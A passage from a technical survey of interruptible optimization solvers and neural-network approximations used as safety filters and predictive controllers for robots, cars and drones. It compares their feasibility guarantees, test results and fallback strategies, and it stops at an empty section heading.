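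A computer has to follow this "safe gradient flow" in steps, and a step can leave the feasible set. *Anytime-Feasible First-Order Optimization via Safe Sequential QCQP* (Wang and Fazlyab, 2025) illustrates this with a solver looking for the lowest point in a disc of radius 1. At (1, 0), on the right edge, the filtered direction points straight down, along the tangent. Any step in that direction leaves the disc, and a step of 0.1 ends about 0.005 outside.

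Wang and Fazlyab add a quadratic term to the condition, which turns the direction inward:

$$\nabla g_i(z)^\top v \le -\alpha\, g_i(z) - w_i\|v\|^2 .$$

With $w=1$, the direction at (1, 0) becomes (−0.29, −0.71). A full step now lands exactly on the circle, halfway along the arc to the lowest point. Each later step covers half of the remaining arc.

To see why this works in general, let $L_i$ bound how fast the gradient of $g_i$ changes. Then a step of length $t$ gives

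$$g_i(z+tv) \le (1-\alpha t)\,g_i(z) + t\Big(\frac{L_it}{2}-w_i\Big)\|v\|^2 .$$

From a feasible $z$, neither term is positive if $t\le 1/\alpha$ and $t\le 2w_i/L_i$. Since $L_i$ is rarely known, the algorithm tries a full step first and shortens it until all the constraints hold and the objective has fallen enough. The inequality ensures that this search succeeds before the step becomes vanishingly small. Because the search checks the original constraints, an inaccurate direction can't make an accepted point infeasible.

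Each iteration must solve a smaller optimization problem to find its direction. The approach has no benefit in a barrier filter, because with $\alpha = 1$ the problem that the safe gradient flow solves for its direction is the filter's own QP. It is more useful for nonlinear constraints, such as those in a predictive filter for a car among obstacles.

The method is still slow. Wang and Fazlyab used it to plan paths for four cars around three round obstacles, a problem with 320 variables and 2,320 constraints. The full method took 186.5 s on a laptop. Including only the constraints close to their limits, fewer than a tenth of the total, reduced this to 49.5 s. A standard SQP solver lowered the objective faster but slightly violated the constraints before it converged. A controller wouldn't have to wait for the whole run, but it would need at least one complete iteration to improve on the starting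 plan.

### A barrier in the cost

Another approach adds a penalty that rises steeply near each limit. *ROTEC* (Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a command governor, an add-on that changes the reference command of an existing controller as little as possible. Each new command must keep the machine within its constraints if held constant from then on, so with an exact model the previous command is always a feasible starting point.

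Let $r$ be the desired command, $v$ the modified one and $c_i(v)\le0$ the constraints. ROTEC aims for the slightly stricter limits $c_i(v)\le-1/\beta$ and works with the function

$$\mathcal B(v,\lambda) = \tfrac12\|v-r\|^2 - \sum_i \lambda_i\log\big(-\beta\,c_i(v)\big).$$

The logarithm is zero at the stricter limit and goes to minus infinity at the true one. The command $v$ moves down the gradient of $\mathcal B$. Each multiplier $\lambda_i$ grows while $v$ exceeds the corresponding stricter limit, which pushes $v$ back harder, and otherwise shrinks toward zero. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues prove that in continuous time $v$ never crosses a true limit.

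The proof of exponential convergence to the optimum has a gap. It requires $\mathcal B$ to be curved in both the multipliers and the command, but $\mathcal B$ is linear in the multipliers. The gap leaves the rate at which the command improves unproven, but it does not affect whether the command is feasible.

If the processor has to stop early, the governor uses the latest command only if it passes a test, and otherwise keeps the previous one. With the cost function above, the test is whether the latest command lies inside the sphere whose diameter runs from the previous command to the desired one, and the optimum always passes.

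Hosseinzadeh and colleagues simulated a governor that limits a car's steering to prevent rollovers. The governor shared a processor with another task that needed up to 30 ms in every 100. An ordinary governor took up to about 200 ms per solve, so it could run only every 300 ms. Its squared tracking error was 1.82 times that of a governor that had unlimited computing time and ran every 100 ms. ROTEC also ran every 100 ms but stopped whenever its time was up, and its error was on average 1.34 times that of the governor with unlimited time. It prevented a rollover in 2,000 simulations of a sharp turn followed by a countersteer. With only 10 microseconds per period, it still satisfied the constraints, though the steering followed the driver's command more slowly.

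As with the safe gradient flow, the proof doesn't cover a solver that moves in steps. Suppose the wall robot has a limit of 0.5 m/s, a proposal of 2 m/s and β = 100, so the stricter limit is 0.49 m/s. If the solver starts with the speed and multiplier at zero and uses a step size of 0.1, the speed rises to 0.2, 0.38 and then 0.542 m/s. The last step exceeds both limits, and the logarithm is undefined at the new point.

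*Practical Considerations for Implementing Robust-to-Early Termination Model Predictive Control* (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, 2025) solves this problem for REAP, the MPC version of the method. Before every update, its program measures the distance from the current plan to each limit and chooses a step size that moves the plan no farther than the nearest one. This keeps the plan feasible however large the gradient is. But the steps shrink near a limit, and a plan that reaches one stays there until the next period.

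They compared this rule with fixed step sizes in 1,000 simulated flights of a small drone. The fixed steps were 0.001 times the rates below:

| Rate | Constraint violations |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 85.2% |
| 0.005 | 48.9% |
| almost zero ($2\cdot10^{-16}$) | 0% |
| adapted to the nearest limit | 0% |

The near-zero rate is safe only because the plan hardly changes. REAP starts each period from the shifted plan, so at this rate the drone ends up following its terminal controller. With the adaptive rule, the control cost stayed within 0.3% of exact MPC even when the solver had only half of each 0.2 s period. On a real Parrot Bebop 2 drone, with the calculations done on a desktop computer, the solver completed 37 updates per period on average and the drone satisfied all its constraints.

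### Tightening the constraints

Constraint tightening offsets a solver's error by giving the solver stricter limits. OSQP's default tolerances allow the wall robot to exceed its 0.5 m/s limit by up to 0.0015 m/s, so giving the solver a limit of 0.4985 m/s is enough.

Protecting against interruption requires a much larger margin, because the residual is larger before convergence. For a proposal of 2 m/s, the splitting solver from the earlier example exceeds its limit by 0.25 m/s after three iterations and by 0.002 m/s after ten. To make three iterations safe, the program has to lower the limit to 0.25 m/s. If the solver then has time for ten iterations, it returns about 0.252 m/s, about half the speed that would have been safe.

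A margin can also leave no feasible action. Suppose a person walks toward the robot, which must back away at 0.1 m/s or more, while a wall behind it limits its speed to 0.102 m/s. A margin of 0.0015 m/s on both limits would require a speed of at least 0.1015 m/s and at most 0.1005 m/s, which is impossible.

The margin also creates a problem for a predictive controller in the next period. The solver's plan satisfies the true limits but may violate the stricter ones, so shifting it forward one period may not give a feasible plan for the next tightened problem. Van Leeuwen and Kolmanovsky (2024) handle this for linear systems in *Suboptimal Model Predictive Control with a Computation Governor* by adjusting the margin each period. While the target stays the same, the margin shrinks as the machine settles. They prove that the problem then stays feasible from a restricted set of starting states,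 provided that the solver's errors disturb the machine only weakly.

Their solver, a splitting method, stops when both its residual and its estimated distance from the exact solution are below the margin. It estimates that distance from the change over the last two iterations and an assumed convergence rate. In their example, each iteration may reduce the error by as little as 0.1%, so the estimate is 999 times the observed change.

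The computation governor keeps the number of iterations low by moving the target gradually. If the next problem would differ too much from the last, the governor moves the target only part of the way or not at all, so the warm start remains good. In a simulation of a point mass, the governor took an average of 311 iterations per period. Solving exactly for the original target took 550, and solving exactly for the gradually moving target took 1,380. Total computing time fell proportionally less, from 7.64 s with the original target to 6.10 s with the governor, partly because the governor also solves two small linear programs.

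This solver is not safe to interrupt at any moment, because a deadline can come before it reaches the margin. Van Leeuwen and Kolmanovsky also estimated the convergence rate and the sensitivity of the solution by sampling, so the guarantee in their example depends on the samples including the worst case. The verification methods of the previous section could supply a proven residual for a fixed number of iterations, but only for the problems they cover.

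### Miniature race cars at 30 Hz

Numerow, Zanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently robust suboptimal MPC for autonomous racing with anytime feasible SQP*, tested interruptible MPC on physical 1:28 scale cars on a track 46 cm wide. The controller ran on a laptop at 30 Hz, which left 33 ms per period.

Ordinary SQP linearizes the constraints, so its intermediate results usually violate the true, curved ones. Feasible SQP adds an inner loop that keeps the old derivatives but evaluates the true constraints again after each step. Take the constraint $y^2=2$ and a guess of 1.5, where the derivative is 3. The inner loop repeats

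$$y \leftarrow y - \frac{y^2-2}{3},$$

which gives 1.4167, 1.4144 and 1.4142. The derivative is out of date after the first step, but the loop can only come to rest where the constraint holds exactly. In the full method, each inner step solves a QP. When the steps have shrunk to zero, the plan satisfies all the nonlinear constraints, although it may not be optimal. The outer loop then computes new derivatives to improve the plan further.

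The controller can therefore stop after any outer iteration, but not in the middle of an inner loop. In the tests it ran a single outer iteration per period and compared well with both alternatives, one standard SQP iteration and the general solver IPOPT:

| Test | Inner loop converged | Time relative to one standard SQP iteration | IPOPT's time relative to feasible SQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real car, run 1 | 97.8% | 1.54 | 3.57 |
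| Real car, run 2 | 98.2% | 1.58 | 3.58 |
| Real car, run 3 | 97.5% | 1.57 | 3.76 |
| Simulation, disturbances up to 1 cm | 98.1% | 1.27 | 3.88 |
| Simulation, up to 2 cm | 97.2% | 1.34 | 3.79 |
| Simulation, up to 4 cm | 97.7% | 1.40 | 3.68 |
| Simulation, up to 8 cm | 96.0% | 1.54 | 3.32 |

The simulated disturbances displaced the car in both coordinates at each time step. On the real car, solves took 8 ms on average and stayed well below 30 ms, and the car drove many consecutive laps of about 5.5 s. The plans had objective values 8 to 9% lower than those from one standard iteration, which violated the constraints. These time and objective comparisons include only solves in which the inner loop converged.

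When the solver didn't converge, the controller used the shifted plan. On the real car this happened in about 2% of periods, or three to four times per lap, and Numerow and colleagues report that it worked well.

In this study, a "feasible" plan could still leave the track. Each plan had to satisfy hard limits on torque and steering and end on a precomputed lap, but the edge of the track was a soft constraint, which a plan could violate at a high penalty. If the penalty is large enough, the optimal plan leaves the track only when no feasible plan stays on it. A plan from one outer iteration solves a slightly different problem, so the penalty must be large enough for that problem too.

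### Surviving several failures in a row

In the first run on the real car, the solver failed in 2.2% of periods. If failures at that rate were independent, two in a row would happen about once every 70 seconds. Numerow and colleagues therefore ask how many consecutive failures the controller can tolerate. During these failures, the car follows its stored plan without correcting it, and disturbances push it off course.

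They prove that after $M$ failures the MPC problem is feasible again if every disturbance is at most

$$\delta = \frac{\rho-\sigma}{L_w\,L^{N-k}\,\big(1+L+\dots+L^{M-1}\big)} .$$

The car must be able to return to its precomputed lap within $k$ periods from anywhere within a distance $\rho$ of it. Even without disturbances, continuing the plan may leave the car up to $\sigma$ away from the lap, so disturbances can add at most $\rho-\sigma$ to that distance. $L_w$ measures how far a disturbance moves the car in one period, and $L$ bounds how much each period amplifies an existing error.

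The sum in the denominator is the error that builds up during the failures. The factor $L^{N-k}$ is how much that error grows over the rest of the plan, until the car begins its return to the lap. For a plan of 20 periods with $k=5$, $L=1.1$, $L_w=1$ and $\rho-\sigma=10$ cm, the largest permitted disturbance is 2.4 cm for one failure, 0.39 cm for five and 0.15 cm for ten.

The theorem shows that some positive δ exists for any permitted number of failures, but Numerow and colleagues don't calculate it for their car, so it is unclear whether their simulated disturbances of up to 8 cm were within the bound. The theorem also ensures only that a feasible plan exists after the failures, not that the car stays on the track during them, and the track edge remains a soft constraint.

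### When the starting point is infeasible

Most of these methods depend on a feasible starting point, and an unexpected disturbance can make that point infeasible. Suppose the wall robot is driving at 1 m/s and should now be 15 cm from the wall. Its stored plan continues at 1 m/s for one more period of 0.1 s and then stops, 5 cm from the wall. If someone pushes the robot 10 cm closer, the stored plan would take it 5 cm past the wall. Stopping immediately is still feasible, since the robot can slow down by 1 m/s per period, but the solver has to find that plan first.

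The methods cope with this differently:

- Wang and Fazlyab assume a feasible start, so their guarantee doesn't apply.
- ROTEC and REAP can't even begin, because they would have to take the logarithm of a negative number.
- Safe gradient flow can begin, but if α is 1, the violation of 5 cm may still be 0.7 cm after two units of solver time. If the deadline arrives then, the plan still hits the wall.
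- Feasible SQP often has to start from an infeasible guess, because any disturbance moves the car away from the state where the shifted plan begins. Until its inner loop converges, it has no feasible plan to return.
- A splitting solver with tightened constraints doesn't need a feasible start, but a poor one can take it longer to bring the residual below the margin.

Time-distributed optimization, which carries an unfinished solution into the next period, has the same difficulty because a large disturbance can move the new solution too far away for the solver to reach.

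Constraint tightening can also protect the starting point. If the filter had accepted only plans that end at least 10 cm from the wall, the stored plan would have remained feasible after the push. But the robot would then always have to stay farther from the wall, and a push of more than 10 cm could still make the stored plan infeasible.

A barrier filter doesn't need a stored plan if the robot can stop instantly, because standing still is then feasible at any distance from the wall. If the robot needs time to brake, a push can leave it too close to the wall to stop, like the car in the first section.

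## Can a neural network stand in for the solver?

An amortized solver is a network that outputs approximate solutions directly. An engineer typically solves many sample problems offline and trains the network to map each problem's data, such as the measured state, to its solution. At run time, the network is fast, and its computing time hardly varies because it performs the same arithmetic for every problem. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018), Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues measured 3 ms for a network on a control problem that took a solver 0.71 s on average.

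Unlike a learned warm start, an amortized solver leaves no other solver in place to enforce the constraints, so its output may violate them.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose a network replaces the wall robot's filter, with γ = 1 per second. In 99% of the test states, the robot is far from the wall and the correct output is the proposed speed. A network that always copies the proposed speed is exactly right in these states. In the remaining 1%, it outputs 2 m/s where the limit is 0.5 m/s. Its average error is only 0.015 m/s, although it never reduces an unsafe speed.

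A network whose error never exceeds 0.01 m/s can still be unsafe if the error points toward the wall, and ordinary training penalizes errors toward and away from the wall equally. The errors don't average out over time, because the network always gives the same output for the same input. A robot moving slowly along the boundary therefore gets nearly the same error every period, and by the earlier bound $\varepsilon/\gamma$ it can end up 1 cm beyond the wall.

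*Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) makes the same point about predictive controllers, where small approximation errors alone generally do not guarantee constraint satisfaction or stability.

### Treating the network's error as a disturbance

If the engineer knows a bound on the network's error, constraint tightening restores the guarantee. A network that imitates a filter with the limit $\gamma d - 0.01$ never exceeds $\gamma d$, as long as its error stays below 0.01 m/s.

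Hertneck and colleagues apply this idea to nonlinear MPC. They first design a robust controller that keeps the machine within its constraints even if a disturbance of up to η changes every input, then train a network to imitate this controller. If the network's output always lies within η of the controller's, its error is one of the permitted disturbances, and the proof for the robust controller also applies to the network.

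The robust controller pays for this with stricter constraints. In its plan, the limits on the state $k$ periods ahead shrink by the fraction

$$\varepsilon_k = \varepsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,k}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}},$$

where ε is proportional to η, and ρ < 1 measures how quickly feedback reduces a deviation. In their example, a chemical reactor whose coolant flow ranges from 0 to 2, they chose η = 0.0051, about a quarter of a percent of the range. With ε = 0.0022, ρ = 0.9913 and a plan of 180 periods, the limits shrink by 27% by the end of the plan. An older robust design would have permitted an error of at most $10^{-41}$, which no network could achieve.

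Recent results are conditional in the same way. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) proves that a feasible state leads to another feasible state if the network's error stays below a given bound. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), the permitted error is inversely proportional to $L^{N-1}$, where $N$ is the number of periods in the plan and $L$ bounds how much each period amplifies a deviation. For a plan of 20 periods, $L^{N-1}$ is about 6 if $L$ is 1.1, but more than 2,000 if $L$ is 1.5.

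### How many test runs the guarantee needs

Someone still has to show that the network satisfies the bound. Hertneck and colleagues do this statistically, by drawing starting states at random and simulating the machine under the network's control until it reaches the terminal set. They also solve the robust MPC problem at every state along the way. A run passes if the network's answer never differs from the solver's by more than η.

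Successive states in one run depend on each other, which weakened the statistical guarantees for learned warm starts. Counting whole runs avoids this problem because runs from independent starting states are independent.

Let $\mu$ be the true probability that a run passes and $\tilde\mu$ the share that passed among $p$ runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart they can be:

$$\mathbb P\big(|\tilde\mu-\mu|\ge\epsilon\big)\ \le\ 2e^{-2p\epsilon^2}.$$

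Setting the right side equal to a small number δ and solving for the margin gives, with confidence $1-\delta$,

$$\mu \ \ge\ \tilde\mu-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2p}} .$$

For the reactor, 99.87% of 34,980 runs passed, so about 45 failed. With δ = 0.01 the margin is 0.87 percentage points, so with 99% confidence, at least 99% of runs pass, as intended. The whole procedure, including 1.6 million training samples, took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

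The required number of runs grows with the inverse square of the permitted failure rate. If every run passes, the formula requires:

| Share of runs that must pass | Runs for 99% confidence | Runs for 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,060 | 2,902 |
| 99% | 26,492 | 72,544 |
| 99.9% | 2.6 million | 7.3 million |

Much of this effort is avoidable because Hoeffding's inequality is loose when failures are rare. If at least 1% of all runs would fail, the chance of 459 passes in a row is below 1%. So 459 runs without a failure are enough to support the 99% claim, for which the table lists 26,492, and 4,603 are enough for 99.9%.

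The inequality also requires the number of runs to be fixed in advance. Hertneck and colleagues' procedure adds runs until the test passes, which gives a bad network several chances to pass by luck. This probably made no difference in this example, since an exact binomial calculation with 45 failures supports a share of about 99.8%.

A failed run may still satisfy every constraint, because meeting the error bound is sufficient for safety but not necessary. However, the guarantee allows up to one unsafe run in a hundred, and it applies only to starting states drawn from the same distribution as the test states.

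The bound was harder to meet on a real robot arm. In *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2019) trained a network with about five million parameters on 50 million samples. They divided the permitted disturbance between model errors and network errors, and measured a network error by its effect on the next state. Only about 90% of the sampled points met the bound. If points failed independently, just 12% of 20-step runs would meet it at every step, and they acknowledge that this is not enough for a high-probability guarantee.

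The network did make the arm much more responsive. It ran every 40 ms and reacted to a change within 1 to 40 ms, compared with 400 to 800 ms for the robust MPC. No failures occurred in the reported experiments, although the arm sometimes exceeded its input limits, mainly because of measurement noise and strong feedback. The network's task was also easier, since it had to keep the arm from hitting itself but not from hitting other obstacles.

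### Covering the state space with training samples

In *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, Wu and Drgoňa (2026) seek a guarantee that doesn't depend on probabilities. In differentiable predictive control, a program simulates the machine under the network's actions and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the objective function and constraint violations along the simulated path. This training requires no solved examples.

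For each state $x$ on a training path, let $x^+$ be the next state under the trained network, and define the margin

$$r(x) = h(x^+) - (1-\beta)\,h(x), \qquad 0<\beta\le 1 .$$

A positive margin means that the network satisfies a discrete barrier condition with room to spare. If the margin $r$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, it can't become negative within a distance $r(x)/L$ of the training state $x$. The condition therefore holds throughout a ball around each training state with a positive margin. If these balls cover every safe state that the machine can reach, the network is safe in all of those states.

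Suppose a network drives the wall robot at $4d$ metres per second, with a period of 0.1 s and β = 0.5. The margin is $0.1d$, and the paper's formula gives $L$ = 1.9. A training state half a metre from the wall certifies 2.6 cm on either side. Covering all distances from 0.5 m down to 1 cm takes 38 training states. No finite number can extend that coverage to the wall, because the margin falls to zero there. Wu and Drgoňa recommend enforcing a positive margin, which would make this robot back away when it touches the wall.

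Wu and Drgoňa use a compactness argument to show that finitely many balls are always enough. But the argument assumes a network with a positive margin in every reachable safe state. Such a network is already safe, and the argument doesn't show that training will produce one. Their theorem that more samples never raise the violation rate also relies on a strong assumption, that the existing balls stay fixed. Retraining on more samples changes the network's margins and its $L$, so old balls can shrink.

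The number of balls also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Covering a 12-dimensional cube takes at least 750 billion balls if each has a radius one-tenth of the cube's side. In one experiment, 16 training samples were enough to stabilize a linear model of a 12-state quadcopter from all 2,000 test states, but it is implausible that 16 balls covered that space. Wu and Drgoňa call their theorem an existence result and leave bounds on the number of samples to future work.

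So far, the evidence for these controllers is also statistical. After training on 1,000 random maps, a simulated wheeled robot hit no obstacles on 1,000 new ones. With 99% confidence, its failure rate on such maps is below about 0.5%.

*CG4AI* (Magnouche, Driouch and colleagues, 2026) also enforces constraints during training. It mixes the outputs of several networks, using a linear program to set the weights so that the mixture satisfies linear constraints at a chosen list of inputs. A search for the input with the worst violation can extend the list, but for inputs not on it, the guarantee depends on how reliably that search finds violations.

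### Repairing the output

A controller can correct the network's output before using it, instead of relying on training. In *DC3* (2021), the network outputs only some of the variables, and a completion step calculates the others from the equality constraints. In a predictive filter, the network could output the control inputs, and the completion step would calculate the states from the system model. A correction step then reduces the inequality violations by gradient descent. Violations can remain when this step stops, as with any truncated solver.

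Nguyen and Donti (2025), in *FSNet*, repair equalities and inequalities together. For equalities $h(s)=0$ and inequalities $g(s)\le0$, they define the total violation

$$\phi(s) = \|h(s)\|^2 + \|\max(g(s),0)\|^2$$

and minimize it, starting from the network's output. Training runs through these repair steps. It rewards a low objective value after the repair and penalizes the distance that the repair has to cover, so the network learns to output points that need little correction.

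Their convergence theorem has three conditions: a feasible point exists, the gradient of φ changes at a rate of at most $L$, and φ satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with a constant $\mu$, as in HardNet++. Gradient descent with step size $1/L$ then gives

$$\phi(s_k) \le \Big(1-\frac{\mu}{L}\Big)^k \phi(s_0).$$

φ is a squared violation, so reducing the violation a thousandfold means reducing φ a millionfold. If $\mu/L$ is 0.01, the theorem guarantees this after about 1,375 iterations. In the experiments, Nguyen and Donti used a faster method, L-BFGS, which the theorem doesn't cover.

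They tested FSNet on 2,000 convex QPs with 100 variables. The violations below are sums over all constraints of a problem:

| Method | Mean equality violation | Mean inequality violation | Largest inequality violation | Time per problem, solved singly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained with a penalty | 0.22 | 0.023 | 0.23 | 0.8 ms |
| DC3 | 5 · 10⁻¹³ | 0.13 | 0.26 | 27 ms |
| FSNet | 0.00013 | 0.0000016 | 0.00007 | 90 ms |
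| OSQP | 1 · 10⁻¹³ | 2 · 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 · 10⁻¹⁴ | 70 ms |

FSNet's violations are small enough that modestly tightening the constraints would absorb them, but violations on new problems could exceed the largest one seen in a test. DC3 might do better with other settings. In a separate test on conic problems, increasing the step size of its correction reduced the violations substantially, but increasing it further made the correction diverge.

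The speed advantage depends on whether the problems arrive together or one at a time. FSNet solved all 2,000 at once on a graphics processor in 0.12 s, compared with 3.8 s for OSQP on an ordinary processor. But a controller receives one problem per period, and FSNet was slower than OSQP on single QPs. On nonconvex problems, FSNet was 2.7 to 117 times faster than the general solver IPOPT even when solving them one at a time. A nonlinear predictive filter might therefore benefit more than a barrier filter.

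### Formulas with a feasible result

For some constraints, a formula can turn any network output into a feasible action without iterating. *HardNet* (2024), the predecessor of HardNet++, introduces such a layer for constraints $A(x)u \le b(x)$ whose coefficients may change with the input. A formula of this kind is easy to derive if the rows of $A$ are linearly independent:

$$u = u_{\text{net}} - A^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}\max(Au_{\text{net}}-b,\,0).$$

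Multiplying both sides by $A$ gives $Au = \min(Au_{\text{net}},\,b)$. Each violated constraint ends exactly at its limit, and every other constraint keeps its old value.

This also avoids the jump described in the section on solving times, which came from correcting only the violated limits. With the same limits, $u_1 \le 0.5$ and $u_1+u_2 \le 1$, the formula returns (0.5, 0.5) for both (2, −1) and (2, −0.99). Its output changes continuously, as the barrier theorem requires, but the correction is larger than necessary. The nearest feasible action to (2, −1) is (0.5, −1), so the formula pushes the robot sideways by an extra 1.5 m/s.

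The main restriction is that there can't be more constraints than commands. Nearly parallel constraints can also make the matrix inverse produce enormous commands. *HardNet* proves that, within these limits, networks with such a layer can still approximate any function that satisfies the constraints.

*RAYEN* (2023) handles fixed convex sets, including those with quadratic and conic constraints. It starts from a known point inside the set and moves in the direction given by the network's output, stopping at the boundary if the step would cross it. In the corner example, standstill can serve as the interior point. The proposal (2, 2) then becomes (0.3, 0.3) m/s, where the ray meets the second wall's limit, while the nearest feasible action is (0.5, 0.3). *RAYEN* reports computing times 20 to 7,468 times shorter than those of existing algorithms, but leaves constraints that change with the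 input to future work. The method therefore suits fixed actuator limits better than barrier conditions, which change as the robot moves.

### Checking every plan before using it

Hose and colleagues neither bound the network's error nor repair its output. Their network outputs a whole plan, and the controller uses the plan only if it passes a check. Otherwise, the controller continues with a stored plan that it already knows to be safe. In every period, the algorithm does the following:

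1. Measure the state $x$.
2. Evaluate the network to obtain a plan $\hat{\mathbf u}$ of $N$ inputs.
3. Simulate the model under $\hat{\mathbf u}$ from $x$. The plan passes if every input and state satisfies its constraints and the last state lies in the terminal set.
4. If the plan passes, compare its cost with that of the stored plan $\tilde{\mathbf u}$ and select the cheaper one. If it fails, select $\tilde{\mathbf u}$.
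5. Apply the first input of the selected plan.
6. Remove that input, append one from the terminal controller, and store the result as $\tilde{\mathbf u}$ for the next period.

Suppose the wall robot that needs time to brake is 0.3 m from the wall, with a stored plan of 1, 0 and 0 m/s. If the network outputs 2, 2 and 1 m/s, the robot travels 0.5 m in the simulation, so the controller rejects the network's plan and drives at the stored plan's 1 m/s. If the network outputs 1.5, 0.5 and 0 m/s, the robot would stop 0.1 m from the wall, so the controller accepts the plan.

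The safety proof is an induction over the periods. The initial stored plan is feasible by assumption. If the stored plan is feasible in some period, the selected plan is feasible too, because the controller selects either the stored plan or a network plan that has passed the check. The last step turns the selected plan into the shifted plan from the first section, which is feasible in the next period if the model is exact and the terminal controller keeps the machine in the terminal set. The stored plan is therefore feasible in every period.

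This argument does not depend on the network. If the network output random numbers, the controller would reject nearly all of them, follow the initial plan to its end and then hand over to the terminal controller. The machine would be safe but gain nothing from the network.

The cost comparison in step 4 is needed only for convergence to a target, as in the theorem of Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings, so a safety filter can omit it.

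Hose and colleagues simulated the chemical reactor with a shorter plan than Hertneck and colleagues, and a quadcopter with ten state variables that had to avoid a wall:

| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| Network plans feasible at random test states | 99% | 72% |
| Safe simulations without the check | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe simulations with the check | 100% | 100% |
| Periods in which the controller used the stored plan | 48.8% | 8.2% |
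| Share of these in which the network's plan violated a state constraint | 0.2% | 72.5% |
| Share of these in which the network's plan had the higher cost | 99.9% | 40.6% |

Without the check, the network violated a constraint in about 15% of the quadcopter simulations. In one simulation, the network's plans were feasible at first, but then the quadcopter flew into the wall. With the check, the controller switched to the stored plan for three periods and the quadcopter avoided the wall.

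How often the controller uses the stored plan is a poor measure of how dangerous the network is. On the reactor, the network was nearly always safe, but the controller still used the stored plan in almost half of all periods because that plan often had a slightly lower objective value. A rejection can have more than one reason, so the last two rows of the table can add up to more than 100%.

Evaluating the network and checking its plan took 0.08 ms for the reactor and 0.21 ms for the quadcopter, with most of that time spent on the simulation. The solver acados took about 0.4 s and 1.6 s to converge on the same problems. This several-thousandfold difference overstates the network's advantage, because acados ran without a warm start and needed many iterations due to the terminal constraint. The network and check were about ten times faster than a single SQP iteration, which doesn't guarantee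 a feasible plan.

A better network still improves performance, because the controller rejects fewer of its plans. Hose and colleagues therefore train it to imitate a robust MPC with slightly tightened constraints. If the network's error stays within the corresponding bound, every plan passes the check. Hertneck and colleagues need the same condition for safety, but here violating it only reduces performance. Generating the training data still took a lot of computation, with 4,100 processor-core hours spent solving 9.6 million problems for the quadcopter.

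The guarantee requires an exact model, because a disturbance can make the stored plan infeasible in the same period that the network's new plan fails the check. The controller also needs a feasible plan at the start. It can begin at rest, where such a plan is easy to construct, or use one computed offline for a known starting state. Hose and colleagues also suggest running the network unchecked until it produces its first feasible plan, but the machine has no guarantee until then.

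## What should the system do when no certified action arrives?

Sooner or later a control period ends without a certified action, and the controller must send the motors a fallback command. Hose and colleagues use a stored plan that has already passed a check. Many layers have no such plan, and several common substitutes are safe only under conditions that the designer may not have verified.

### Timeouts, numerical failures and infeasible problems

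A layer can fail to return a certified action for three reasons. The solver can time out, meaning it is still working when the period ends. It can fail numerically, stopping without a usable result, for example because it divided zero by zero. Or the problem can be infeasible, meaning no action satisfies all the constraints.

The right response depends on why no certified action arrived. After a timeout, the controller may only have to get through one period, because the next problem may be easy. After a numerical failure, the program should also discard the stored solution, or the next solve may start from a NaN. If the problem is infeasible, more computing time won't help, and the controller has to violate some constraint.

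Solvers report a status code at the end of a run, but the code may not reveal which of these cases has occurred:

- When a primal active-set solver reaches its iteration limit in the corner example, it has a safe action to return. A dual solver has none, but both can report the same code.
- An infeasible problem can look like a slow one. OSQP failed to recognize some of Wu and colleagues' infeasible problems within 500,000 iterations.
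- A report of infeasibility can be wrong. A local solver for a nonconvex predictive filter may give up after searching only near its starting guess.

A controller with a stored plan can run a better test by simulating the plan from the measured state. If the plan still satisfies every constraint, a safe action exists, whatever the solver reported. If the plan violates a constraint, a disturbance or a new obstacle has probably invalidated it, and the problem may really be infeasible. For a filter with a single barrier constraint, the interval check of Autenrieb and colleagues can often determine whether the problem is feasible without a solver.

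### Passing the proposal through, repeating the last command, or braking

The simplest response is to send the network's proposal to the motors unfiltered. If the wall robot is half a metre from the wall and the proposal is 2 m/s, the robot hits the wall after a quarter of a second. The program can at least check first whether the proposal satisfies the constraints, which takes far less time than solving the QP. If it does, the proposal is a certified action and the robot can use it.

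Passing an unchecked command through makes sense only if its source is more trustworthy than the filter. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over when a pilot is about to hit the ground. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), it must not intervene when one of its supporting subsystems has failed, so the pilot keeps control. With a faulty navigation sensor, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A neural network that needs a filter rarely deserves the trust given to a pilot.

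Some schedulers automatically repeat the last command, which is safe for as long as someone has proved that the machine can hold it. The wall robot can hold its speed limit for $1/\gamma$ seconds before it touches the wall. If the filter includes a margin for $m$ missed updates, the controller can repeat a certified command $m$ times, after which it needs another fallback.

Braking to a stop requires enough room and a safe place to stop. A wall robot that commands its speed directly can stop anywhere in front of the wall. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m, so braking is a valid fallback only if the filter kept those 25 m free before the failure.

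Stopping can be the wrong choice even when there is enough room to stop. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) simulate a robot in a corridor with a moving obstacle that fills the corridor's width. A robot that stops in the corridor gets hit, and it can't outrun the obstacle, which travels at 3 m/s while the robot's top speed is 1.5 m/s. The robot must reach a pocket in the side wall. From 3 m away, this takes at least two seconds, during which the obstacle travels 6 m.

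A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so it has to fly a safe circle instead. A spacecraft can come to rest relative to a nearby one, but this can lead to a collision later. For example, one of Hobbs and colleagues' simulations uses an orbit that lasts 102 minutes. Suppose a spacecraft in that orbit must stay at least 500 m from its target, and it comes to rest 1 km ahead of the target and 50 m above it. Under their equations of motion, it drifts back and passes only 350 m above the target about 53 minutes later. The same equations also allow elliptical paths around the target that need no thrust, and the spacecraft can wait safely on one whose shorter half-axis is at least 500 m.

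### How long a stored plan lasts

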